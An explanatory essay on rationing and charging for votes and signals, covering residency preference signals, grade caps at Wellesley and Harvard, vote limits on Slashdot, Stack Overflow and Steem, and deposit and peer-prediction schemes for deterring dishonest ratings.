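For an applicant, an extra application is a small burden compared with the risk of ending up without a place. But if everyone applies more widely, nobody's chances improve. Suppose 1,000 applicants each apply to 20 of 100 programmes, so that each programme receives 200 applications. If they all apply to 60 instead, each programme has 600 applications to read for the same number of places, and each one is weaker evidence of the applicant's interest.

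Applications to residency programmes rose steadily for a decade. According to *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties* (2023), programmes that couldn't read them all often relied too heavily on academic measures and had no good way to tell who really wanted to come. Some applicants could show interest by working at a hospital as a visiting student or by having a professor speak to the programme on their behalf, but this took money or connections.

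Programmes in otolaryngology, the treatment of the ear, nose and throat, tried preference signals in the 2021 application season. Applicants received interview offers from 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others. The difference held for both strong and weak applicants. By the 2025 season, 93% of the specialties in the application system were using signals, according to AAMC's *Program Signals*.

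Some specialties use a single tier, in which all signals are equal. The number each applicant gets ranges from 5 in family medicine to 30 in orthopaedic surgery, according to *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025). Other specialties use two tiers, with a few gold signals for an applicant's favourites and a larger number of silver ones. Internal medicine, for example, allows 3 gold and 12 silver.

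The next table shows the share of applicants that the median programme interviewed in the 2026 season (AAMC, 2026). It covers graduates with an MD, the standard American medical degree.

| Specialty | Signal (gold, if there are two tiers) | Silver signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | 86% | – | 59% |
| Family medicine | 78% | – | 49% |
| Neurology | 64% | – | 20% |
| Psychiatry | 58% | – | 10% |
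| Surgery | 35% | – | 9% |
| Urology | 46% | – | 2% |
| Otolaryngology | 37% | – | 1% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 26% | – | 0% |
| Internal medicine | 62% | 50% | 11% |
| Diagnostic radiology | 71% | 50% | 5% |
| Anaesthesiology | 67% | 43% | 1% |
| Dermatology | 61% | 14% | 0% |

One exception is programmes that combine internal medicine with psychiatry, where the median rate was 40% with a signal and 45% without, though only 13 programmes offer this training.

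A signal also doesn't make up for other disadvantages. In family medicine, the median programme interviewed 12% of the foreign medical school graduates who sent it a signal, and 49% of the MD graduates who didn't.

### How much of the gap is due to the signal?

According to the AAMC's guide, applicants signal programmes that suit their career plans, are near their families or in places where they want to live, and seem likely to interview them. So many would have had a better than average chance there even without a signal.

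Suppose a programme ignores signals and interviews 60% of the applicants who suit it and 10% of the rest. If 80% of the applicants who signal suit the programme, it will interview 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, of them. If only 20% of those who don't signal suit the programme, it will interview 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%, of them. Signalling appears to raise an applicant's chances of an interview by 30 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

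Researchers have adjusted for some of these differences. *Impact of Preference Signals* examined the 2022 season in dermatology, general surgery and internal medicine. Applicants who signalled were still more likely to get an interview after the researchers accounted for their scores on a national licensing exam. This held for both men and women, and whether or not applicants belonged to an ethnic group underrepresented in medicine. But an exam score doesn't measure how well someone suits a particular hospital.

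Location captures part of that. Applicants can also state which regions they prefer, and AAMC's *Exploring the Relationship Between Signaling, Geographic Preferences, & Interview Invitations* (2026) gives median interview rates for each combination of signal and regional preference. The psychiatry figures cover all applicants, not just MD graduates.

| | Applicant prefers the programme's region | No stated preference | Applicant prefers other regions |
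|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 48% | 14% | 20% |
| No signal | 9% | 2% | 2% |

Applicants who signalled got far more interviews whatever region they preferred, so location can't explain the whole gap. But among those who signalled, applicants who preferred the programme's region did more than twice as well as the rest. Other kinds of fit that nobody recorded, such as research interests, could matter as much.

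One source of bias has the opposite effect. In the 2022 season, applicants were not supposed to signal their own medical school's hospital or any hospital where they had trained as visitors. Those hospitals knew them and may have been likely to interview them anyway, which would raise the interview rate for applications without a signal.

Even a perfect measure of how much signalling helps one applicant would overstate how much the system helps applicants as a group, because programmes have a limited number of interviews. Suppose a programme used to interview 100 of its 1,000 applicants. After signals are introduced, it interviews 80 of the 200 who signal and 20 of the 800 who don't. Signallers are now 16 times as likely to get an interview (40% versus 2.5%), but the programme still holds 100 interviews. The hope is that more of those interviews go to people who would join the programme if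 they could.

### When a signal becomes an entry ticket

In orthopaedic surgery, the median programme interviewed none of the MD graduates who applied without signalling it. In anaesthesiology, dermatology and otolaryngology, it interviewed almost none. An application without a signal is nearly useless in these specialties, so the number of signals allowed effectively caps the number of serious applications. An orthopaedic applicant with 30 signals has a realistic chance at only 30 of about 200 programmes.

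The size of the allowance may help explain this, because a larger allowance makes a signal less impressive and its absence more damaging. Suppose an applicant is interested in 60 programmes. With 5 signals, a programme that receives one learns that it is among the applicant's top five. A programme that doesn't receive one learns very little, since 25 of the 55 programmes without a signal are still in the applicant's top half. With 30 signals, a programme that receives one learns only that it is in the top half, and a programme without one learns that it is in the bottom half.

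Competition probably matters too. Orthopaedic programmes interviewed only 26% of the MD graduates who did signal, so they had plenty of interested applicants and little reason to consider anyone else. The self-reinforcing effect in Coles and colleagues' theory may add to this, because an applicant who signalled other hospitals is more likely to end up at one of them.

When signals work as an entry ticket, applicants know which applications are worth making and can skip the rest, so programmes have fewer to read. But someone who uses every signal on programmes that are out of reach can't make up for it by applying more widely. A signal also doesn't guarantee an interview. At the median rate, 30 signals would bring an MD graduate about eight orthopaedic interviews.

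### Few signals or many?

The American Academy of Family Physicians argues in *Why Family Medicine is Maintaining Five Program Signals* that five signals let applicants show real interest without shutting out those who didn't signal, whereas a larger number or a tiered system can turn into an unofficial cap on interviews. In family medicine, 96% of applicants used at least one signal, and 59% of residents ended up at a programme they had signalled. The other 41% got places at programmes they had not signalled, so applying without a signal was still worthwhile.

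Applications per person also fell in family medicine, so a specialty may not need 30 signals to reduce them. But AAMC's guide lists drawbacks of small allowances. Signals pile up at a few popular programmes while others receive hardly any. Some applicants feel unable to signal every programme they care about, and a programme can't assume that an applicant who didn't signal it is uninterested.

With a large allowance, applicants can signal both ambitious and safer choices. AAMC's guide also suggests that larger allowances are likely to reduce the number of applications. But programmes learn less from each signal.

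Gold and silver signals are meant to provide both benefits. In internal medicine, a silver signal was worth nearly as much as a gold one in 2026. In dermatology, the rate was 61% with gold and 14% with silver, so applicants there may feel that only gold signals count.

The Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine (AAIM) is keeping its 3 gold and 12 silver signals for the 2026–27 season. AAIM's *2026-27 Tiered Program Signals for IM Residency Programs* reports that applicants now apply to fewer programmes and that signals have spread more widely, though they are still far from even. The average university programme receives 218 gold and 726 silver signals, while the average independent community programme receives 67 and 288. If the average university programme read only applications with a signal, it would still have more than 900 to read.

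In theory, the right number of signals can differ by specialty. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* finds that the number needed depends on the number of applicants per place, how far people agree about which programmes are best, and how much interviews change people's minds. Most theoretical work looks for the best number of identical signals, but *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) also considers systems with several types of signal.

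### Quotas on top marks

A professor who gives a student an A is endorsing the student to employers and graduate schools. The professor gives up nothing by doing this, and students like it, so top grades become inflated in much the same way as five-star ratings. A few colleges have responded by rationing top grades.

Wellesley College capped the average grade in most of its courses at B+, so professors had to balance each A with lower grades. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) studied the results in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*. The humanities and most social sciences had to change their grading, but economics and the sciences did not, because their grades were already lower. Comparing the two groups let the researchers separate the effect of the cap from other changes at the college.

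Professors complied, and grades became less bunched at the top. But fewer students took courses or majored in the affected departments, and students there gave their professors lower ratings. Grade gaps between racial groups also widened. The loss of students helps explain why a single professor or department seldom fights grade inflation alone.

Harvard has now adopted a stricter rule. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that about two thirds of letter grades had become straight A's, and that the median grade average at graduation had risen from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years. Rinard's *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026) reports that the share of A's in philosophy rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year.

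In May 2026, professors voted by 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20% of its undergraduates, plus four. They also voted to award honours by students' average percentile rank instead of their average grade. Professors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, so nobody knows yet whether it will make grades more informative. Harvard FAS's *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026) records an estimate that about 35% of grades would be A's under the cap, all else being equal. An A would then place a student roughly in the top third of a class instead of the top two thirds. But A-minuses are not limited, so grades may bunch there instead. Rinard, who voted for the cap, plans to give at least an A-minus to everyone who does truly excellent work.

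The dean of undergraduate education has urged professors to follow the cap before it takes effect. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) reports that in three arts departments, all but two of 152 courses would have exceeded the cap in 2024–25. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, has added a weekly writing assignment and now grades attendance and punctuality. He worries about having to give his best performer a B while a student who only meets the written criteria gets a higher grade. A quota forces professors to rank students, but they may rank them by whatever is easiest to measure.

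The Harvard Crimson's editorial board objects in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that the same quota makes little sense for courses such as Mathematics 55, which only very well-prepared students take. Yale was considering its own cap in November, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

The four extra A's protect students in small classes, but they also make A's easier to get in those classes. A lecture course with 150 students can award 34 A's, or 23%, while a seminar with 10 students can award 6, or 60%. If Harvard split the lecture course into 15 such seminars, the same students could receive 90 A's. A promoter gets around a vote budget similarly by opening more accounts, although seminars are much more expensive than fake accounts.

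## What happened when websites charged for votes or limited them?

Hospitals and colleges can identify the person using each allowance, but a website can usually identify only the account. Many sites have still charged for votes or limited them, though few have measured what changed. Slashdot's records are detailed enough to study, and Stack Overflow dropped one of its charges on a known date, so voting before and after could be compared. For most other sites, there is little evidence beyond the rule itself and the operators' reasons for it.

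### Five points that expire

Slashdot is a technology news site where readers discuss each story. In 2003 it had about a third of a million visitors a day, and the median story drew 257 comments. Each comment had a score from −1 to +5, and readers could hide those with low scores. Most comments from registered users started at +1, and anonymous ones at 0.

Slashdot let only some readers change the scores of comments. It gave users with good records five points at a time, and each point raised or lowered one comment's score by 1. Unused points expired after three days. Slashdot tied the supply of points to the number of comments, so there were never enough to raise every comment to +5.

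In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) analysed Slashdot's records for June and July 2003. In those two months, users posted 489,948 comments, and 24,069 people cast 293,608 votes. Raising a comment from 1 to 4 takes three positive votes, so even if every comment had started at 1 and every vote had been positive, voters could have raised only a fifth of the comments to 4. About one in ten comments actually finished at 4 or 5, and about one in four at −1 or 0. Voters were also much more willing to criticise than eBay's buyers. About 21% of their votes were negative, although Slashdot asked them to concentrate on promoting good comments.

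Slashdot asked users to judge whether a sample of other users' votes were fair. They judged 94% of the positive votes and 77% of the negative ones fair. Only about 2% of voters had their votes judged unfair in more than half of the reviews.

This result can't be attributed to scarcity alone. Slashdot also chose its voters by their record and used the reviews to remove bad voters, and there was no comparison group of ordinary users with unlimited points. Reviewers saw each vote before judging it, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

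The system was worse at covering everything. Only 28% of comments received any vote, and the chance depended heavily on when people posted them.

| Position in the discussion | Comments that received a vote | Median wait for the first vote |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 59% | 22 minutes |
| Middle | 25% | 79 minutes |
| Last fifth | 7% | 288 minutes |

A typical discussion was half over after 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Of the votes that at least two thirds of reviewers thought were unfair, other voters reversed only 34% of the positive ones and 40% of the negative ones.

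Voters might have corrected more mistakes if they had had more points, since each correction used one up. But Lampe and Resnick attributed much of the problem to voters overlooking the mistakes. Voters could hide low-scoring comments, as any reader could, so they often never saw a good comment that someone had unfairly marked down. They reversed 57% of unfair negative votes on comments with a score of 4, but 25% of those on comments at −1. The researchers suggested pointing voters to comments that needed a second look.

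The study did not measure manipulation, but the rules would have made it difficult. Apart from paid staff, nobody cast more than 164 votes in the two months, or fewer than three a day. An attacker who wanted to raise a comment's score quickly would have needed several accounts that already had good records and happened to hold points. He couldn't have saved points for later, as he could with storable votes.

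### A reputation point for each downvote

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, takes reputation points from users who downvote. Users earn these points mainly from other people's upvotes. Stack Overflow's *The Value of Downvoting, or, How Hacker News Gets It Wrong* (2009) sets out the original rules. An upvote gave the post's author 10 points and took none from the voter. A downvote took 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter. Users could cast at most 30 votes a day and needed 100 points before they could downvote.

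The operators wanted to keep downvotes because readers can't tell a dull post from a wrong one on a site with only upvotes. They charged points for downvotes so that people would use them only when they felt strongly. The rules also limited revenge. Someone who spent a whole day's votes on an enemy could take away 60 points, but he lost 30 of his own and had to wait until the next day to continue.

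By 7 March 2009, users had cast 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes, and Stack Overflow offered this ten-to-one ratio as evidence that its design worked. The evidence is weak, because newcomers could upvote long before they could downvote, most of the posts may have been good, and many people dislike criticising strangers even when they aren't charged for it. On Slashdot, which charged no more for a negative vote than for a positive one, positive votes still outnumbered negative ones by nearly four to one.

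When a vote uses up reputation points, casting it is also only as hard as getting the points. A single upvote from a friend gave the author of an answer enough points for ten downvotes.

In 2010 the site added a limit aimed at the users who downvoted most. After 300 votes, a user could cast at most two downvotes for every upvote. Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) explains that mass downvoting was making the site less friendly, and estimates that the limit would affect about six people out of more than 100,000. The limit hardly burdens other users, unlike the one-point charge, which applies to everyone who downvotes a bad answer.

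Stack Overflow soon decided that charging voters a point for each downvote was discouraging useful votes. In June 2011 it made downvotes on questions free but kept the charge for answers. Its post *Optimizing For Pearls, Not Sand* (2011) explains that someone who finds a poor answer can write a better one, which voters will lift above the first. Adding another question doesn't improve a list of poor questions, so the site needed readers to mark the bad ones down. The old rule charged these readers even though they had already lost time on a bad question and were saving other people's time by downvoting it.

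Yang (2020), in *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation*, used the removal of this charge to find out how downvotes affect the people who receive them. The change was useful because it had nothing to do with any particular user. Simply comparing users with and without downvotes would be misleading, since people who ask bad questions may be more likely to leave anyway. Yang found that downvotes on their questions made people less likely to ask or answer again. Those who did return wrote longer posts, which Yang takes as a sign of greater effort.

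This is one of the few measured effects of changing the charge for a vote, though it is an effect on the people who received votes. It also suggests that the charge had discouraged downvotes, because the method works only if removing the charge changed how people voted. It doesn't show whether the additional downvotes were as accurate as the earlier ones.

### Running out of votes

Stack Overflow's daily limit later rose to 40 votes, ten of which can only be used on questions. The same rule applies on other sites in its network, Stack Exchange, where it has puzzled some users. In *Why can I only vote 37 times*, a user who had reached the limit asked why it wasn't 40. The answer was that a person can vote on up to 30 answers a day, and trying to vote on a 31st ends their voting for the day, even if they have voted on only seven questions.

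A daily limit is hardest on people who read much more on some days than on others. *Amortize voting limits over a rolling week* is a request from a user who cast about 200 votes a week but wanted to cast anything from 20 to 60 on a given day. The limit was 40 a day, or 280 a week. It would block 20 votes, a tenth of the total, for someone who wanted to cast 50 on two days and 20 on each of the other five. The user proposed a limit of 280 over any seven days, but a commenter pointed out that this would let an attacker cast all 280 in one day.

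Codidact, a smaller question-and-answer site, introduced a daily voting limit because a troll was trying to downvote every question and kept opening new accounts to escape suspension, according to *Why is there a voting limit?*. Each user now gets a minimum number of votes, five by default, plus one for each reputation point earned. A new account has 5 votes, and a user with 101 points has 105. To downvote 500 questions in a day, the troll would need 100 new accounts instead of one. Established users would rarely notice the limit, but it restricts genuine newcomers as much as the troll.

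iFixit, a site about repairing things, has both a charge and a limit. Its co-founder, Kyle Wiens, described the rules as 15 downvotes a day at 2 reputation points each, for users with at least 200 points. The site later cut the number to 5. It had not found that abuse came mainly from new accounts or those with little reputation, so iFixit preferred to limit how much harm any one person could do and let as many people as possible vote. Moderators are exempt. Yet Wiens also called too little voting the site's biggest problem historically, which is a reason to limit downvotes alone.

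On other sites the budget never refills. The software company Superhuman runs a forum where customers vote for topics, and each vote stays in use until the customer withdraws it. Some long-standing members had to take votes away from old topics to support new ones, so an old topic's total could fall even though nobody had changed their mind about it. Superhuman's *You get a vote! You get a vote!* announced a higher limit, which will grow as newcomers take part in discussions.

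None of these sites appears to have compared the quality of votes before and after a limit. Such limits may not make people choosier, because someone who doesn't know that votes are scarce has no reason to save them for the best posts. The users who asked about the limits on Codidact and Stack Exchange learned of them, or of how they worked, by running out of votes. A limit like this can slow down an attacker even if it doesn't help readers judge how much honest voters care.

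### Stack Overflow's free votes

A reputation threshold requires people to earn points before they can vote. By 2025, newcomers to Stack Overflow needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote. In an experiment called "Safely expanding voting access", the site gave newcomers "free votes" before they had earned those points, and it has since extended these votes to all users.

Stack Overflow (2025) describes free votes as a way to teach people how voting works and involve them early. It believes this is among the most effective ways to bring new users back. Its announcement includes no figures on how many returned or how many of the new votes were fake, so the word "safely" in the experiment's name describes an aim.

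*If more users could vote, would they engage more?* (2023) had already questioned how much difference easier voting would make. It discussed an earlier plan to open up voting on Stack Exchange, and argued that most people on the network's mathematics site probably wouldn't notice a change and that the company was likely pursuing a small improvement that took little work. It also mentioned gentler thresholds elsewhere, such as on Discourse, a widely used forum program, where people start to earn trust by reading and don't first have to write something that others like.

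### Steem paid its voters

Steem is a blockchain with its own currency, and Steemit is the best-known website built on it. Authors earn newly created currency when people vote for their posts, and the voters, known as curators, get a share. The designers hoped this would encourage people to find good writing.

Votes on Steem are not equal. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) describes how the weight of a vote depends on three numbers multiplied together:

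tokens the voter has locked up × remaining voting power × strength the voter chooses.

*A Puff of Steem* notes that counting tokens instead of accounts can make Sybil attacks impossible. But this doesn't stop someone with a lot of tokens from using them selfishly.

Under the usual settings, a full-strength vote used up 2% of a person's remaining voting power, and about 20 percentage points came back each day, enough for around ten full-strength votes. People could cast more, but each vote then counted for less.

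Suppose an honest reader likes 100 posts equally and votes for all of them at full strength in one sitting. Under the voting power rule, the last vote has only about 14% of the weight of the first, so the posts the reader happened to open first do best. *A Puff of Steem* (2018) worked out the exact conditions under which a system like Steemit's puts posts in the right order, then simulated 100 honest voters and between 1 and 100 selfish ones. It concluded that both the voting power rule and the profit from voting for oneself may make the ranking worse.

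Steemit tried to discourage people from voting for posts before reading them, which was tempting because early voters could earn more if a post became popular. A vote cast one minute after publication earned only a thirtieth of the usual curation reward, and votes earned the full reward only after 30 minutes. Whatever the voter lost went to the post's author, so authors who immediately voted for their own posts received both parts and lost nothing.

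Selling votes was another way to profit. People paid automated accounts, often called bid bots, to vote for their posts. *SteemOps* (2021) cites an analysis of Steemit's payment records in which more than 16% of currency transfers went to curators suspected of being bots. The same analysis found a network of accounts supplying the bots. The transfer figure doesn't show what share of votes people bought, but it measures behaviour on a live site where every vote used up part of a budget.

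The budget failed to prevent this because it made votes valuable. Anyone who voted for a good post gave up the money that vote could have earned elsewhere, so voting honestly was less profitable than selling votes.

### Steem's new rules in 2019

In August 2019, Steem changed its rules in an update called Hardfork 21. *HF21* lists three changes that the update's developers expected to make self-voting and bid bots less profitable than rewarding good posts.

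One change would split a post's reward equally between its author and its curators, who had received 75% and 25% respectively, according to Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*. The next table shows what a voter could earn from a vote that adds $1 to a post's reward. It ignores the timing rule and assumes that a buyer pays the author's whole share for the vote.

| What the voter does | Old rules | New rules |
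|---|---|---|
| Votes for somebody else's post | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Votes for his own post | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Sells the vote | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Honest voting paid twice as much as before, but a selfish voter still earned twice as much as an honest one, so the new division couldn't achieve the developers' aim by itself. *The Reduced Author Rewards of The Economic Improvement Proposal* complains that the new division also took money from people who worked hard on their writing and had never bought a vote.

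The second change gave each Steem user a separate allowance for downvotes, which reduce a post's reward. Downvotes had previously used the same voting power as upvotes, so users who downvoted self-voters earned less from curation. Like Stack Overflow in 2011, Steem had been penalizing users for downvotes that benefited everyone else.

Downvotes could make honest voting more profitable than selfish voting. If other users cancel a share *d* of the rewards from selfish votes, a selfish vote earns 1 − *d* dollars. Under the old division, honest voting paid better only if *d* was above 75%, and the new division lowered that threshold to 50%.

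The third change was to the formula that turns votes into money. Posts that would have earned more than 20 STEEM, the site's currency, would earn more, and the rest would earn less. A self-vote on an obscure comment would therefore bring in less. But the formula also gave people a reason to pool their votes. A commenter on *Steemit update HF21 testnet SPS EIP rewards API SMTs* gave the example of a user with modest holdings whose vote added 8 cents to a comment, of which the author received 6. Under the new formula the author would get nothing, because the payment would fall below the minimum of 2 cents. The commenter expected such users to sell their votes or lend their tokens to large accounts.

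The vote-selling service Smartsteem also prepared for the change. In *The Future*, it told its sellers that they would earn less from sales and much more from curation. Buyers stood to gain less from each vote, so Smartsteem planned to adjust its prices to preserve their profit.

All of these are forecasts that interested parties made around the time of the change. They show that the new rules made honest voting more attractive relative to buying votes, but not how many people stopped buying them. A later comparison would also have to account for the many users who left in March 2020 for Hive, a rival copy of the network, after a dispute over who controlled Steem.

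### Paying to join

Some sites charge for an account but not for each vote. MetaFilter, a discussion site founded in 1999, has charged new members a one-time $5 fee since 2004. Registration had been largely closed before that, so the fee made it easier to join.

In October 2023, X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines a smaller fee, about $1 a year, to post, reply or like. Those who didn't pay could still read posts and follow people. X said the fee was meant to reduce spam and automated accounts, not to make a profit. In April 2024 its owner, Elon Musk, said a small fee for new users was the only way to stop the bots.

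The $1 annual fee would matter to someone who buys accounts in bulk, because it would raise the price of each account from 10 cents, the cost of a phone check, to $1.10, though he could spread that over a year of attacks. A genuine user who likes 1,000 posts a year would pay a tenth of a cent per like.

No published study appears to compare manipulation before and after either fee. X's test would be hard to interpret because new users had to verify a phone number as well as pay, so either requirement might have caused a fall in spam. Manipulators could also have opened accounts outside the two countries in the test.

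### The argument at LessWrong

LessWrong lets people vote on as many posts and comments as they like, and gives more weight to votes from users whose writing has received many upvotes. Only its yearly review uses a quadratic budget. Users have argued several times over whether everyday votes should also be scarce.

*Improving on the Karma System* argues against unlimited votes, using reasoning from a video by the YouTuber Vihart. Some readers skim and vote on everything, while others think carefully and vote rarely. Suppose that 10 skimmers each vote on 100 posts a day and 90 careful readers each vote on 5. The skimmers are a tenth of the users but cast 69% of the votes, so posts that make an immediate impression do well and difficult ones suffer. If every user were limited to 5 votes a day, the skimmers' share would fall to 10%.

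The worry about skimming has some support. *SteemOps* cites research that found most users of Reddit, a much larger discussion site, don't read the articles they vote on. However, a budget only limits how often skimmers vote and doesn't make them read the five posts they choose.

One LessWrong user proposed giving each person a fixed number of upvotes and downvotes per day, perhaps rising with the logarithm of their karma, the site's name for reputation. Unused votes would expire, as on Slashdot. The user hoped this would make people consider whether a post deserved a vote. Others replied that scarcer karma would be more desirable, so people would write to collect it, much as web publishers write for search engines. Another thought the limit would add stress without improving the posts much. The proposer became less sure of the idea.

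One of the site's developers later raised a more practical objection, that a vote budget turns a pleasant action into a chore. A reader with free votes only has to decide whether a comment is good or bad, but a reader on a budget must also think about what else might deserve the vote. People also hate using up things they might need later. The developer had finished four *Final Fantasy* video games and used only two health potions in more than 200 hours of play, always keeping the rest for a harder fight.

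If voters behave like this, many will save votes that they never use. LessWrong hasn't tested this, and Slashdot's records are partial evidence against it, since more than 24,000 people used their points in two months. But Slashdot's points expired after three days, so people had little reason to save them. Slashdot also asked each person for only a few votes at a time, whereas LessWrong relies on readers routinely voting on everything they read.

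The user who had proposed the later scheme suggested letting software budget people's votes. They would vote as before, and each vote would count for less if they voted a lot. Readers wouldn't have to do the arithmetic, and skimmers would have less influence. But Steem's voting power worked in much the same way, and the hundredth post a reader upvoted in a day got about a seventh of the support of the first. LessWrong could avoid this by dividing each person's influence equally among all the votes they cast in a month, as its review already does when someone overspends. The scores of old posts would then keep changing as their readers voted on new ones.

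## Can the cost be made to fall only on dishonest voters?

A fee or a vote budget burdens everyone who votes, which is why Stack Overflow stopped charging for downvotes on questions. A deposit might not burden honest voters, because they get it back if their votes pass a later test. If the test were perfect, only dishonest voters would lose their deposits.

A site can't see whether a vote was honest, so it has to test something it can see, such as whether the vote agrees with the majority, with another rater or with later ratings, or whether the voter has been right before. Each of these tests sometimes punishes an honest voter or misses a dishonest one.

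### How good the test has to be

In an earlier example, an honest endorser valued endorsing a good item at 5, and a paid promoter gained 20 from endorsing a bad one. Suppose each puts down a deposit of 30, and the test makes 80% of promoters and 10% of honest endorsers forfeit it. The promoter expects to lose 24, so he doesn't endorse. The honest endorser expects to lose 3 and still takes part. If the test made 30% of honest endorsers forfeit the deposit, they would expect to lose 9 and would stop endorsing.

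This promoter gains four times as much from endorsing as the honest endorser does, so a deposit can deter him without deterring the honest endorser only if the promoter is more than four times as likely to forfeit it.

The most accurate test would be to wait for real evidence, but it may never arrive. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes a network on which researchers would publish papers and assess each other's work. Assessors would lock up some of their reputation until later events supported or contradicted their assessments. Members would also lock up reputation when they vouched for a newcomer, and lose it if the newcomer turned out to be a fake account or part of a collusion ring. Prost has not built the network, but in simulations it rarely settled whether a criticism was right, because the necessary evidence was seldom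 available.

A site that rarely reaches a verdict needs impractically large deposits. If it reached a verdict on only one vote in ten and returned the other deposits, it would need a deposit of 300 instead of 30 to deter the same promoter. The honest endorser would still expect to lose only 3, but might not have 300 to lock up.

### Agreement with the majority

A majority vote gives an immediate verdict on every voter. Some blockchain projects and writers have therefore proposed rewarding people who vote with the majority, or "slashing" (confiscating) the deposits of those who don't. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago and Andrew Hall of Stanford analyse the idea in a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*. (a16z crypto is the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz.)

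In their model, a project wants people to study a proposal before they vote, but can't see who has done so. Suppose everyone starts out 60% sure that option A is better than option B, and a voter can find out for certain by doing $11 worth of research. The project pays a reward to each voter who sides with the majority. If the others do their research, a voter who does the same is sure to get the reward. A voter who skips the research and guesses A gets it 60% of the time. Research is worthwhile only if it adds at least $11 to the expected reward, so the reward must be at least 11/0.4, or $27.50. In general, it must be at least

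cost of research / (1 − chance of guessing right).

If everyone were 90% sure of A, the reward would have to be $110, and if they were 99% sure, $1,100.

In a16z crypto's example, a project wants three votes, two of them informed. Voting and research cost the three voters $23 in total, but the project has to pay them $71.50. Each informed voter gets $27.50, and the third gets $16.50 just for voting, because otherwise he would do better to pose as an informed voter and guess. If the project could see who had done the research, it would have to pay only $58.

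A deposit can provide part of the incentive. With a reward of $23 and a deposit of $4.50, being in the majority is still worth $27.50 to a voter, but guessing is less profitable. The project could then pay the third voter $12, which brings the total back to $58. If everyone were 90% sure of A, however, the deposit would have to be $87, and an informed voter who disagreed with a mistaken majority would lose all of it.

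Neither rewards nor deposits can stop voters from guessing what the crowd will do. If a voter expects the others to skip the research and vote for A, learning that B is better doesn't help her, because voting for B would put her in the minority. It is therefore also an equilibrium for everyone to vote for A without research. If votes are visible while voting is open, as they are on most blockchains, later voters can copy earlier ones.

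The majority test also punishes informative votes. On eBay in 1999, nearly everyone who complained would have lost their deposit under this test, although the rare complaints provided much of the information in the ratings.

A group that controls most of the votes passes the test automatically. Suppose 40 honest voters and one person with 60 fake accounts put down $1 per vote, and the site shares the forfeited deposits among the winners. The attacker gets his own $60 back and takes $40 from the honest voters, after paying perhaps $6 for the accounts. Prost would destroy forfeited reputation instead of giving it to anyone. Destroying the forfeited deposits would remove the attacker's profit, but the honest voters would still lose their money.

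The a16z crypto analysis is theoretical. The closest field experience comes from Steem, where paying voters did not stop them from selling their votes. Bueno de Mesquita and Hall suggest rewarding only accounts that have contributed to a project before or that lock up their tokens for a long time.

### Agreement with another rater

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. It pays raters according to how well their reports predict what somebody else will report. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains it with an example about plumbers.

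Suppose that 80% of plumbers are good and satisfy 90% of their clients, while the rest are bad and satisfy only 15%. Alice hires Bob. If he does good work, the chance that he is a good plumber rises to 96%, and the chance that another client will be satisfied with him is 87%. If he does bad work, those figures fall to 32% and 39%.

The site pays Alice only if her report matches another client's. It pays $1.54 if both reports are positive and $2.62 if both are negative. The table shows what she can expect to earn if the other client is honest.

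| Alice's experience | She reports good work | She reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Alice earns $1 more on average by telling the truth, whatever happened.

When bad work is rare, the site has to pay more for matching negative reports than for matching positive ones. If 95% of plumbers were good, a client who got bad work would still expect another client to be satisfied 67% of the time. If the site paid the same for every match, as it would with majority rewards, she would do best to say the work was good. If it paid four times as much for two negative reports as for two positive ones, both she and a satisfied client would do best to tell the truth.

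Jurca and Faltings consider only payments to raters, because most forums can't fine people. But a site could turn the same scheme into a deposit by charging everyone $1.34 to submit a report. On average, honest clients would then break even after good work and gain 26 cents after bad work, while clients who lied would lose $1 after good work and 74 cents after bad work. A promoter who praised a plumber he knew to be bad would lose about $1.11 per report.

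That is too little to deter someone with more at stake. In the earlier eBay example, a fake rating was worth $8.10 to a new seller. The site could multiply all the amounts until a false report cost the promoter $8.10, but the charge would then be almost $10. A satisfied client would lose all of it whenever the other client was dissatisfied, which would happen 13% of the time.

The site must also know how common good plumbers are and how often they satisfy their clients, and the clients must share these beliefs. A site would have to guess these figures for a new product.

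Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this scheme, but not the only one. Jurca and Faltings point out in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* that clients can all earn more by always giving the same answer. Each client earns $1.40 on average if everyone is honest, $1.54 if everyone reports good work, and $2.62 if everyone reports bad work. Clients don't need to know each other to collude, since a website could publish which answer pays best.

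### Payments that resist collusion

In their 2009 paper, Jurca and Faltings solve this by comparing each report with at least three others and paying for near agreement instead of unanimity. In the plumber example, a positive report earns $6.29 if exactly two of the other three reports are positive, and a negative one earns $12.37 if exactly two of the other three are negative. If all four agree, nobody is paid. A tiny payment for being the only dissenter then gives each member of a unanimous group a reason to report differently.

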